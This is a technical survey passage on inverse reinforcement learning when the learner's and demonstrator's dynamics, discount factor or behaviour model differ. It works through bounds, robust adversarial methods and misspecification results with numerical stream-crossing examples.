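Demonstrations can also show an agent which actions are good, but an action that works for the demonstrator may have different effects for the learner. Viano and colleagues study a demonstrator and a learner with the same states, actions, starting point and true reward, but different transition dynamics. The learner knows its own dynamics exactly, but not the reward or the demonstrator's dynamics, and it cannot collect more data in the demonstrator's environment. From the demonstrator, it gets only the occupancy, which is the discounted share of time the demonstrator spends in each state.

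The learner then looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that reproduce the demonstrator's state occupancy in the learner's own environment. Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, because the right action for reaching a goal changes with the dynamics. To match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, the learner would have to copy the demonstrator's policy in every visited state. Under different dynamics, that policy would generally lead to different states.

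### How much reward the learner can lose

The main theorem compares two learners. One matches an optimal demonstrator who acts in the learner's own environment, and the other matches an optimal demonstrator whose dynamics are a transition error d away. Under the true reward, in the learner's environment, their returns differ by at most

γ |R|max d/(1 − γ)²

where |R|max is the largest absolute reward in any state.

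Since reward depends only on the state, a learner that reproduces an occupancy also reproduces its return. The first learner therefore earns the best return possible in its own environment, and the second earns the best return possible in the demonstrator's. The reasoning behind the simulation lemma bounds the difference between these two returns, which is all the theorem requires.

For d = 0.02 and |R|max = 1, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. Returns can differ by at most 20 in the first case and 200 in the second, so the bound at γ = 0.99 rules out almost nothing.

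Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and support this with a three-state example, which the robot at the stream illustrates. The demonstrator's stone has a slip probability of 0.01, which gives d = 0.02, and the learner's stone never slips. To match the demonstrator, the learner has to jump into the water 1% of the time. Each jump changes the reward on every later step from +1 to −1, so the learner loses γd/(1 − γ), which is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99.

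Both this loss and the bound are proportional to d, but the loss grows linearly with the effective horizon, while the bound grows quadratically. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the loss. The example therefore shows that the bound's dependence on d cannot be improved, but it does not show whether its dependence on the horizon can be.

A small change to the example settles that too. Suppose the robot stands on a rock in midstream and receives +1 for every step it stays there and −1 for every step in the water. The demonstrator's rock is slippery, with a 1% chance of a fall at each step, and the learner's rock is dry. The learner now has to jump off with probability 0.01 at every step, and its loss is

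γd/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd/2)]

which approaches the bound as d shrinks.

| Discount factor γ | General bound | Loss with one risk of slipping | Loss with a risk at every step | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.65 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 1.98 | 99.5 | 200 |

At γ = 0.99, a learner on a perfectly dry rock could earn 100 but earns only 0.5, because it reproduces the demonstrator's accidents. So the loss does grow with the square of the horizon, as long as the risk recurs and the effective horizon is short compared with 2/d.

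Most of this loss comes from choosing actions at random according to the policy. In the stream example, a learner that jumps 1% of the time has inferred that the far bank is worth log 99 = 4.6 more than the water. If it kept that reward and always took the best action, it would always step and lose nothing. This works only if the demonstrator usually succeeds. With a slip probability of 0.6, stepping is still the demonstrator's best option, but the learner would infer that the water is better and would always jump.

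The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. For a demonstrator who follows a maximum causal entropy policy, Viano and colleagues add a second term, which they derive from their lemma on how such policies change with the transition model. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.02, the extra term is about 350, so this version is not useful in practice.

One suggested use of the theorem is to decide how accurate a simulator of the demonstrator's environment must be if a learner builds one and matches the demonstrator's behaviour inside it. The theorem guarantees a loss below 5% of |R|max/(1 − γ) only if d is below 0.0056 for γ = 0.9 and below 0.0005 for γ = 0.99.

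The prediction guarantee also changes meaning. Viano and colleagues restate it for an opponent who may choose any policy that reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy in the learner's environment. The demonstrator's own policy usually isn't one of them. At the stream, the demonstrator always steps, while every matching policy sometimes jumps. The restated guarantee therefore doesn't limit how badly the learner predicts the demonstrator.

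### When no policy can match

So far we have assumed that some policy of the learner reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy. Such a policy would earn the same return as the demonstrator. Exact matching is therefore impossible when the demonstrator's environment allows it to earn a higher return than any policy can earn in the learner's environment, and it does so.

Viano and colleagues propose a test for whether a matching policy exists. Let ρ(s) be the demonstrator's occupancy, P₀(s) the probability of starting in state s, and T_L the learner's transition model. A matching policy has to satisfy, for every state s,

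ρ(s) = (1 − γ)P₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′) π(a | s′) T_L(s | s′, a), where the sum runs over states s′ and actions a

and its action probabilities must sum to 1 in every state. Because ρ is known, these equations are linear in the unknown probabilities. A standard theorem of linear algebra says that a linear system has a solution exactly when adding the right-hand side as an extra column does not raise the rank of the coefficient matrix. The paper concludes that a matching policy exists if and only if the two ranks are equal.

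Equal ranks are necessary for a matching policy to exist, but not sufficient. For example, if the demonstrator never slips and always crosses without entering the water, but the learner slips on the stone with probability 0.05, then matching requires 0.95 × π(step) = 1. The solution is π(step) = 1.053 and π(jump) = −0.053. These values satisfy every equation, including the requirement that they sum to 1, so the ranks are equal and, by the test, a matching policy should exist. But no policy matches, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. The proof includes the constraints on the flow of probability between states and on the sums, but doesn't require the probabilities to be non-negative.

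The same result has two smaller problems. The printed matrix omits a factor of γ that the flow equation contains, and without it the system has no solution for any γ below 1. A corollary also guarantees a matching policy whenever the matrix has full rank, but the matrix never has full rank because one equation is always redundant. Summing the flow equations over all states gives a weighted sum of the equations that make the probabilities add to 1.

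We can still test correctly whether matching is possible by solving a linear program with non-negative unknowns x(s, a) = ρ(s)π(a | s), which standard software does quickly. Matching is possible exactly when, for every reward function on the states, the learner's best policy earns at least as much as the demonstrator's occupancy does. In the stream example, a reward of +1 for the far bank is enough to rule out matching.

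When matching is impossible, the learning loop raises the weight on the far bank without limit. The policy approaches one that always steps, which is the best policy for a learner with a slippery stone. The failure to match does no harm here, whereas successful matching in the opposite case made the learner jump into the water. This will not hold in every environment, since it depends on the closest achievable behaviour also being good. But it suggests that learning is riskier when the demonstrator's world is noisier than the learner's than when it is less noisy.

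### Giving an opponent some of the control

One response to a mismatch is to fit the reward in a candidate environment and then plan with that reward in the learner's own environment. If the candidate is the demonstrator's environment, the learner at the stream recovers a preference for the far bank and always steps. But the learner cannot tell from the data which candidate is right. Even with the right candidate, the bound that Viano and colleagues derive for this strategy is more than twice the bound for plain matching.

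They turn instead to a worst case over transition models. For some number q between 0 and 1, the uncertainty set contains every mixture

(1 − q) T_L + q T̄

where T̄ can be any transition model at all. (The paper writes α for 1 − q, which has nothing to do with the temperature.) The learner looks for a policy that does well under the worst model in the set while still reproducing the demonstrator's occupancy. The demonstrator's dynamics then count as a disturbed version of the learner's own.

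Viano and colleagues describe this set as all models within a transition error of 2q, but it is smaller than that unless the learner's dynamics are deterministic. With a learner's slip probability of 0.05 and q = 0.1, the mixtures cover slip probabilities from 0.045 to 0.145, while a transition error of 0.2 would allow 0 to 0.15. The method therefore makes almost no allowance for a demonstrator whose stone is safer than the learner's.

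Searching over transition models directly is awkward, so the method uses a game instead. At every step, with probability q, an opponent takes over and chooses the worst action available in the current state. The learner can simulate this using only its own transition model. But the game gives weaker protection, because the opponent can produce only outcomes that one of the learner's actions could produce. If the robot could take a dry stone or a bridge but had no way to jump into the water, the opponent could not put it there, and the game would not protect against slips.

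The algorithm starts with arbitrary reward weights and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the occupancy, in the learner's environment, of the combined policy that follows the player with probability 1 − q and the opponent with probability q.
2. Subtract the demonstrator's occupancy and adjust the reward weights to reduce the difference.
3. Solve the game for the new weights, which gives a new player and a new opponent.

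At the end, the learner discards the opponent and acts on the player's policy alone.

Solving the game takes only a small change to the soft recursion. At a temperature of 1, with R(s) as the current reward,

V(s) = R(s) + γq min_b E[V(s′) | s, b] + log Σₐ exp(γ(1 − q) E[V(s′) | s, a])

where a is the player's action, b is the opponent's, and each expectation uses T_L. The opponent's term is the same for all the player's actions, so in any one state the opponent only makes the player a little more random, by shrinking the differences between actions by a factor of 1 − q. Its larger effect is on the values of states. A square beside a cliff loses value because the opponent might step off, and the player learns to stay away from the edge.

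The method works perfectly in the stream example when q = 0.01. The opponent jumps whenever it has control, which accounts for all of the demonstrator's falls, so the player always steps and never gets wet once the opponent is gone. If q is too small, the player has to produce the remaining falls itself. With q = 0.005 and γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.09 instead of 0.18. Viano and colleagues prove that the loss disappears at q = d/2.

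The example is a very favourable one, since the demonstrator's bad luck consists of exactly what an opponent would do. The bound that holds in general is weaker than the one for ordinary matching:

|R|max (γd + 2q)/(1 − γ)²

The additional term bounds the effect of removing the opponent after training. For d = 0.02, q = 0.01, |R|max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 3.8, compared with 1.8 without an opponent.

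Another bound covers cases where exact matching is impossible. It can favour using an opponent, but only if the demonstrator's dynamics are closer to the worst-case model T̄ than to the learner's own, which would be unusual when the mismatch is small. The proof that the robust problem has a solution also relies on the rank condition, so it needs non-negativity as an extra assumption. The theory therefore gives little general reason to prefer the robust method, and the case for it depends on experiments.

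### Tests on grids

Viano and colleagues used four gridworlds, in which each square has its own reward, and one Objectworld, in which randomly placed coloured objects determine the reward. In Objectworld, a square gives −2 if it is within three squares of an object with a blue outer colour, but 0 if it is also within two squares of one with a green outer colour. All other squares give −1. A neural network has to learn this rule even though the objects have inner colours, which are included only as a distraction.

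In all five environments, the agent moves one square in its chosen direction, but with some probability it instead lands on a random square anywhere on the grid. This probability, the noise level, ranges from 0 to 0.2 for the demonstrator and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner. The transition error is then almost exactly twice the difference between the two noise levels.

The ordinary method's return fell steadily as the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the learner's. The robust method's return was much more stable and often close to that of a planner that knew the true reward. This test is harder than the stream because random jumps across a grid are not the moves an opponent would choose.

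The main comparison favors the robust method because the researchers used the best-performing value of q for each plot, which a learner that doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify. They also plotted the results for each value separately. When the learner's noise was 0.05, performance started to decline once the demonstrator's noise passed 0.10 for q = 0.05 and 0.15 for q = 0.1. These results suggest that the method protects the learner roughly until the difference in noise exceeds q.

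Too much caution does less harm than too little. Where q = 0.05 and q = 0.1 were both large enough to cover the mismatch, q = 0.1 did worse. When the demonstrator's environment was no noisier than the learner's, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Setting q well requires a rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics, and the researchers recommend setting q to half the estimated transition error.

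When the demonstrator's environment was less noisy than the learner's, all the methods performed well, including the one without an opponent. This fits the stream example, in which a learner with a slippery stone loses nothing by failing to match a demonstrator with a dry one.

The gridworlds used γ = 0.99. The smallest mismatch tested there, a noise difference of 0.05, makes d about 0.1 and the theorem's bound about 990 |R|max. Returns cannot differ by more than 200 |R|max, so the bound placed no limit on the results, although the ordinary method's steady decline is consistent with its linear dependence on d. Objectworld used γ = 0.7, an effective horizon of just over three steps, and the researchers did not vary the horizon within an environment. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the damage from a mismatch grows with the horizon.

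In a further test, on a gridworld with only three features (two for kinds of danger and one for each step before the goal), the robust method had a clear advantage. Another test added an opponent to a related method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, on a continuous task in which the agent crosses a square and has to avoid a heavily penalised centre. With some probability, the environment ignores the agent's action and moves the agent towards the centre. The robust version did better on average over five random seeds, but this noise behaves much as the opponent would.

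All of these mismatches are differences in the amount of one kind of noise. Neither the grids nor the continuous task includes a systematic difference, such as a car that brakes more slowly than the demonstrator's.

### A demonstrator who plans for the worst

The learner can also model the demonstrator as planning for the worst case. Mai and Jaillet consider a demonstrator who is unsure of the dynamics and therefore chooses cautiously. Their learner knows what the demonstrator is unsure about, whereas in the work of Viano and colleagues the learner lacks information.

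Their method changes one line of the soft recursion. In place of the average soft value of the next state, it uses the lowest average that any model in the uncertainty set allows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min Σ T′(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the minimum runs over all models T′ in the set

The log-sum-exp and the softmax policy do not change. Mai and Jaillet prove that if the set limits each state and action separately, repeated passes still converge to a single set of soft values, and the resulting policy has the best worst-case objective. They also show that the result is the same whether the planner or the adversary commits first.

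In the 20-step slip example, a planner that allows for any slip probability up to 5% on the risky option behaves exactly like one that knows about the slips. At a temperature of 1, this raises its average return by 0.89 compared with a planner that ignores slips, if the slips are real. If there are none, it lowers the return from 19.99 to 15.4. Unlike a higher temperature, the uncertainty set accounts for the specific weakness of the risky option.

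A single limit can also cover all the actions in a state together. The adversary then minimises the log-sum-exp itself, and a small reduction in an action's value lowers the log-sum-exp in proportion to how often the policy takes that action. Mai and Jaillet show that this problem is still convex if the adversary chooses from a closed, convex set. If the limits also connect different states, no algorithm can approximate the best worst-case return in polynomial time unless P = NP.

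The choice of distance affects which errors a planner can allow for. Mai and Jaillet work mainly with sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an estimated model, because these have good statistical properties and the minimum is quick to compute. For a single such limit, computing it adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time of ordinary soft planning. But in the version they use in their experiments, the divergence is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an outcome the estimate gives probability zero. A planner that has never seen a slip, and therefore estimates its probability at 0, will not allow for slips however large it makes the set. A set based on the ℓ1 distance can include models in which slips occur, even when the estimate is 0.

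Longer horizons also require computing the minimum more precisely. To obtain soft values within 0.1 of the correct ones, the stopping rule allows an error of about 0.0003 in each minimum at γ = 0.9 and about 0.0000025 at γ = 0.99. The numerical methods gain precision quickly, so the extra precision adds little to the running time.

To infer a reward, the learner computes the cautious policy for each candidate reward and picks the reward that makes the demonstrator's choices most probable. For the walker who takes the stone 20% of the time, the learning loop gave a weight of −27.7 on falling in, based on a slip probability of 0.05. If the walker instead allows for every slip probability within a divergence of 0.1 from that estimate, the worst case is about 0.17, and the same choices imply a weight of −8.0. A learner that overlooks the walker's caution will mistake it for a strong dislike of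 falling in.

Mai and Jaillet tested the robust method on Objectworld and on a simulated three-lane highway, where the agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of the other traffic. The demonstrators planned for the worst case within uncertainty sets of varying size. In all the tests, policies based on the rewards the robust method inferred lost less true return than those from a standard maximum entropy method. The advantage grew with the demonstrators' uncertainty, and it also appeared when the researchers used the inferred rewards in new, randomly generated environments.

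However, the robust learner was given the exact uncertainty set that the demonstrators had used. The results show how much worse a learner does when it ignores a demonstrator's caution, but they don't show how to measure that caution from behaviour. A learner that assumed too much caution would instead underestimate how much the walker minds getting wet.

Mai and Jaillet also extend the prediction guarantee to uncertain dynamics and present this as an additional level of robustness. But their formula minimises over the dynamics as well as the forecast, so it uses the dynamics most favourable to the forecaster and gives no protection against unfavourable ones.

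### Transfer between bodies

A learner and demonstrator often have different dynamics because their bodies differ, as when a robot learns from a person. In *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, Chen, Monfort, Ziebart and colleagues (2016) drop the requirement that the learner reproduce the demonstrator's occupancy. They start from a loss that measures how poor an imitation is, which the user can choose to suit the task.

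Chen and colleagues then set up a zero-sum game in which the learner tries to keep the loss low and an adversary tries to raise it while staying close to the demonstrated behaviour. The adversary represents uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do, whereas the opponent in Viano and colleagues' work represents uncertainty about the dynamics. Because the learner only has to keep the loss low, a robot facing a slippery stone can do its best to cross without having to match demonstrations of perfect crossings.

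According to Viano and colleagues, the algorithm for transfer needs continued access to the demonstrator's environment, or a model of it, to determine how each of the adversary's policies would behave there. Their own method uses one batch of demonstrations and needs no further access. The two approaches suit different situations. For example, an engineer who can simulate both robots has no reason to treat the first robot's dynamics as unknown.

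The choice of loss determines which parts of the demonstrator's behavior the learner copies. *Learn what matters* (2022) gives the example of a humanoid imitating a cheetah. The humanoid could crawl, which copies the gait, or walk in the same direction, which copies the movement through space. The demonstrations do not determine which is correct. The paper's method trains the learner's policy together with a mapping between the two bodies' states, and searches for a representation of the demonstrator that keeps only the information relevant to the task. Viano and colleagues avoid this question by giving both agents the same states and a reward that depends only on the state.

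*ADAIL* (2020) uses a few dozen demonstrations from a single source environment to train a policy that adapts to changed dynamics, and reports good results on simulated control tasks. The game with the opponent yields one fixed policy that has to cope with every model in the uncertainty set, so it has to be cautious even in an easy environment. An adaptive policy can be less cautious there if it can identify the dynamics.

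*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) addresses the case where the learner has too little data from the target environment to measure its imitation loss there directly. It uses adversarial training to obtain an upper bound on that loss and minimises the bound instead. The loss compares the learner's actions with an expert's. That is reasonable here because the two environments differ only in appearance, so the right action stays the same. If the stone became slippery, the expert's old action could be wrong, and a low imitation loss would no longer imply a high return.

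## How wrong the inferred reward can be

A learner that only has to imitate can use a wrong reward, as long as the resulting policy works. But sometimes we need the reward itself, to learn what a person cares about or to plan for them in a new environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the learner's assumptions about the demonstrator are slightly wrong.

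### What counts as robust

Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as any rule that turns a reward into a policy. One example is the rule that picks the maximum causal entropy policy for a given transition model, discount factor and temperature. The demonstrator has a true reward R* and uses a rule g, so they follow the policy g(R*). The learner sees this whole policy, assumes the rule is f, and infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*).

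The learner's rule f is ε-robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. Skalse and Abate also require that the inferred reward is within ε of the true one when the demonstrator does use f, and that f can produce every policy g can, so that the learner never encounters a policy that is impossible under f. The definition covers every pair of rewards, so a single bad pair breaks the guarantee, however unlikely that pair is.

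### A distance that follows the ranking of policies

Subtracting one reward from another and measuring the size of the difference is a poor way to compare them. Doubling a large reward moves it a long way without changing the ranking of policies. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for crossing a stream are almost equal, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance with three steps:

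1. Consider all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and outcome redistribution, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, unless the length is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, outcome redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The procedure removes all of these differences, so a distance of 0 means the rankings are the same and a distance of 1 means they are opposite. Both statements hold for one particular transition model and discount factor.

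Suppose an agent keeps choosing among three actions in a world with a single state. Step 1 then just subtracts the average reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are at distance 0 from rewards of 20, 10 and 0. They are at distance 0.5 from rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which swap the best two actions, and at distance 1 from rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards. It is a large error, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are at distance 0.71.

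The distance also limits regret. Suppose someone switches to a policy because the inferred reward ranks it at least as high as their current one. Their loss under the true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance. For some switches of this kind, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

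### A wrong temperature

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a learner assuming maximum causal entropy still ranks policies correctly if its only mistake is the temperature. The policy depends on the ratio of reward to temperature, so a learner that assumes a temperature of 2 when the true one is 1 infers rewards twice their true size, and doubling them doesn't change the ranking. If the learner's model is wrong in any other way, the ranking can be wrong too.

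Boltzmann rationality, a related model that applies the softmax to ordinary optimal values, is more robust to misspecification if we only need the right optimal policies. For example, it still finds them when the demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The maximum causal entropy model is not robust in this way because its policy can favour an action that is not optimal.

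A learner can tolerate a wrong temperature only if it is free to rescale the whole reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument, provided the rescaled reward stays within the learner's limit on size. The learner also can't rescale the whole reward if it already knows part of it. Suppose a walker can cross a river by a stone, with a slip probability of 0.05, or by a bridge whose detour costs 1, and falling in costs 40. The stone's expected cost is 2, so it is worth 1 less than the bridge. If the walker acts at a temperature of 1 but the learner assumes 2, the learner will infer a difference of 2. Since it knows the detour costs 1, it will put the stone's expected cost at 3 and conclude that falling in costs 60.

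### Rewards that cancel out

The result is much worse for the transition model. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's model differs from the demonstrator's for even one state and action, however slightly, it is impossible to guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true reward is below 0.5.

Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B, each with an assumed probability of 0.5. Adding 100 to the reward for A and subtracting 100 from the reward for B leaves the expected reward unchanged under the assumed model. The policy is therefore unchanged too, and no amount of data can distinguish the new reward from the old one. But if the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the change raises the expected reward by 51 − 49 = 2, even though the transition error d is only 0.02.

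Suppose outcomes A and B of the gamble are both worth 0 to the demonstrator, who could instead take a sure payoff of 1. At a temperature of 1, the demonstrator gambles 27% of the time. The learner can explain this equally well with rewards of 0 and 0 or with rewards of 100 and −100. Under the true probabilities, the second pair makes the gamble worth 2, so it wrongly ranks above the sure payoff. If the learner's model were more accurate, larger rewards, such as 10,000 and −10,000, could produce the same error.

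The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose one reward consists only of +100 for A and −100 for B, and a second reward is its exact opposite. If the two outcomes are equally likely for the demonstrator, both rewards produce the same policy, so the learner has to give one answer for both. In an environment where the outcomes are not equally likely, the two rewards are at distance 1, and no answer can be closer than 0.5 to both. If the rewards cancel in the learner's model instead, the learner can add any multiple of them to its answer, and a large enough multiple can push the distance to about 0.7 or beyond.

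Skalse and Abate also give a less artificial example, on a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for movements to the left. On slippery ground, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On dry ground they are opposites, so someone who has watched the agent only on slippery ground can't tell whether it would prefer to go right or left on dry ground.

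In their longer study, Skalse and Abate show that even a reward inferred with a perfect model can be at distance 1 from the true reward in an environment with different dynamics. Their later theorems show that, for unrestricted rewards, a nearly correct transition model and discount factor do not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although in 2023 they had expected that they would.

### Misjudging how far ahead the demonstrator looks

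A wrong discount factor causes the same problem, through potential shaping instead of outcome redistribution. Suppose crossing the bridge takes one step longer than using the stone, and the learner assumes γ = 0.9. Adding 90 to the reward for stepping onto the bridge and subtracting 100 from the reward for stepping off it then leaves the value of crossing unchanged, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the demonstrator's discount factor is actually 0.91, the same change lowers that value by 1. With numbers ten times larger, it lowers the value by 10. The theorem again rules out any guarantee below 0.5, as long as the choice of action affects the next state in at least one state.

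If the agent stays where it arrives, the numbers need not be large. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for every step on the far bank is equivalent to a one-time reward of 9 for arriving there. Suppose the robot can also stay on the near bank for 0.5 per step, which is worth 5. Both rewards favour crossing. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 50, while crossing is worth 99 under the per-step reward but still only 9 under the one-time reward. A learner that assumed γ = 0.9 and inferred the one-time reward would therefore keep the robot on the near bank, even though the per-step reward favours crossing.

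Here the learner moved a potential of 10 onto the far bank. In general, a potential of x on a place where the agent stays shifts the value of going there by

x (assumed γ − true γ)/(1 − true γ)

For x = 10, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 when the truth is 0.91 shifts the value by −1.1, and assuming 0.98 when the truth is 0.99 shifts it by −10. The same error of 0.01 has about nine times the effect at the longer horizon. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

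### Why imitation can succeed anyway

This is consistent with the bound of Viano and colleagues, in which the loss from imitation shrinks smoothly with d, because that bound concerns the return of a policy, and a policy can be good even when the reward behind it is wrong. A learner that infers rewards of 100 and −100 and then plans with the same 50–50 model will gamble 27% of the time, as the demonstrator does. However, replacing the 50–50 model with the correct one while keeping the inferred reward can make the resulting policy worse.

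The two results also measure error on different scales. The bound for imitation is proportional to the largest absolute reward. In the gamble, that reward is 100 and d is 0.02, so the bound allows the shift of 2 in one step that we found. Skalse and Abate's distance compares the error with how much reward differs between policies, and here the demonstrator can gain or lose only 1. Viano and colleagues fix a true reward that is bounded and depends only on the state, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every reward, including those with huge values that almost cancel.

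### Do restrictions on the reward help?

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results might not hold if the learner knows that the reward belongs to a smaller class. A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* names as one of the stronger assumptions that can resolve the ambiguity. This is not always enough, because if A and B are states that only the gamble leads to, rewards of 100 and −100 for being in them still cancel.

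*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the exact condition for identifying a state-only reward up to a constant when the transition model is known. The reward is identifiable if and only if every potential that has the same expected next value under all the actions in each state is constant. The gamble violates this condition because a potential of 100 on A and −100 on B has an expected next value of 0 whether or not the demonstrator gambles. If another action leads to A for certain, how often the demonstrator takes it shows how much they want A, and a small error in the model then causes only a small error in the reward. For example, if A is worth 2 to the demonstrator and their other choices show that the gamble is worth 0, a learner that assumes even odds infers −2 for B, when the correct value is −2.08.

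Limiting the size of rewards helps only if the demonstrator's preferences are strong enough. If no reward exceeds 10 in absolute value, an error of d = 0.02 can shift an action's expected reward by at most 0.2. That can reverse a preference of 0.1 for a sure payoff over the gamble, but not a preference of 1.

Skalse and Abate prove a related result about small errors in the observed policy. A walker who takes the stone 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% of the time can have exactly opposite rewards, at distance 1. Requiring all rewards to have the same length does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can lengthen a reward as much as needed while the preference it expresses stays weak. Setting a minimum for the length that remains after step 1 would exclude these cases, but it would assume that the demonstrator is never close to indifferent.

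Skalse and Abate (2023) suggest that a learner may tolerate a wrong discount factor if only one transition carries any reward, because discounting then no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true when outcomes are certain, but not in general. Suppose the only reward is 10, for going through a gate one step beyond the far bank. The stone gets the walker to the far bank in one step with probability 0.95, and the bridge takes two steps. The stone is better if γ is below 0.95, and the bridge is better if γ is above it. A walker with γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 1 takes the stone 40% of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can explain this only with a reward of −8.8, so it concludes that the walker wants to avoid the gate. The inferred reward has the wrong sign whenever the true and assumed discount factors are on opposite sides of 0.95, however close they are.

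Prior knowledge can limit how often such failures happen. If the true reward belongs to some likely set with probability 0.95, and the learner always picks a reward from that set, then a guarantee that holds within the set holds with probability at least 0.95. Such a guarantee requires the set to exclude pairs like those above. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a prior of this kind for rewards that vary over time, choosing the reward that switches least often. Its robustness guarantee covers errors from estimating policies with finite samples, not errors in the transition model.

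A prior that favors small rewards would also have given the right answer in the gamble, where A and B are worth nothing. It would fail for a demonstrator who loves A as much as they hate B, because the learner would infer that the demonstrator is indifferent. A prior of this kind protects the learner when it is right about the demonstrator.

### A more favourable analysis

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also begins with a failure. It shows that when actions are continuous, any dataset allows for a demonstrator whose policy is almost identical to the learner's model but whose reward is very different. This demonstrator departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

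The main theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means the fit worsens at some minimum rate, set by a constant c, as the parameters move away from their best values. The average squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's model of that policy, both evaluated at the true reward.

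With unlimited data, moving the parameters a distance x from the best fit lowers the average log-likelihood by at least cx²/2. The true parameters fit worse than the best ones by at most the divergence, since no model can fit better than a perfect one. So if x is the distance between the true parameters and the best fit, cx²/2 is at most the divergence. For finite datasets, the published proof averages over actions as if the inferred reward had generated them, which is not valid in general.

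The bound can be quite close to the actual error. The walker from the learning loop uses the stone 20% of the time and has a true weight of −27.7 on falling in. A learner that assumes a slip probability of 0.04 instead of the true 0.05 infers a weight of −34.7. The bound on the error is 7.1, and the actual error is 6.9.

The constant c depends on how much the choice of action matters. In this example it is 0.2 × 0.8 times the square of the assumed slip probability. If the bridge were also wet, and the learner thought its chance of a fall was only 0.001 lower than the stone's, c would be 1,600 times smaller and the bound on the squared error would grow accordingly. For rewards that cancel, c is zero and there is no bound. The assumption of Hong and colleagues therefore excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate's proofs rely on. It also has to hold in every state, so a single state where the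 choice doesn't depend on the reward violates it.

For a transition error of d, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2|A|R_max d/(1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest absolute reward. With two actions, R_max = 1 and d = 0.02, this is 8 at γ = 0.9 and 800 at γ = 0.99. For a learner that assumes a discount factor of γ′ when the demonstrator uses γ, they replace d/(1 − γ)² with |γ′ − γ|/((1 − γ′)(1 − γ)). Confusing 0.9 with 0.91 then gives 4.4, and confusing 0.98 with 0.99 gives 200. Since the theorem limits the squared error in the reward, a model with a quarter of the transition error only halves the bound on the reward error itself.

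Their experiments showed no sudden failures. In three gridworlds, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava traps along the way and a 30% chance that any move went the wrong way. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated that chance or discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred goal reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's model. A similar pattern appeared in Lunar Lander when the demonstrator misjudged the effect of the engines or had not finished training.

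Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell.

In all of these tests, however, the learner estimated a single number within a narrow range (1 to 4 for the goal reward, 0 to 1 for the landing pad's position). The rest of the reward was given. The learner could not infer that the demonstrator disliked the goal, and there was no pair of outcomes whose rewards could cancel. The results are encouraging for problems where people know most of the reward in advance, but the tests do not cover the failures that Skalse and Abate describe.

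Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the plain distance between reward parameters, assume that one reward fits the data best, and leave open whether strong concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues list all three as limitations, but they treat the uniqueness of the best fit as separate from sensitivity to a wrong model. In the gamble, the two seem connected, because a wrong transition model causes errors through rewards that can't be distinguished using the data. But a worst case over all rewards includes many that no real demonstrator is likely to have.

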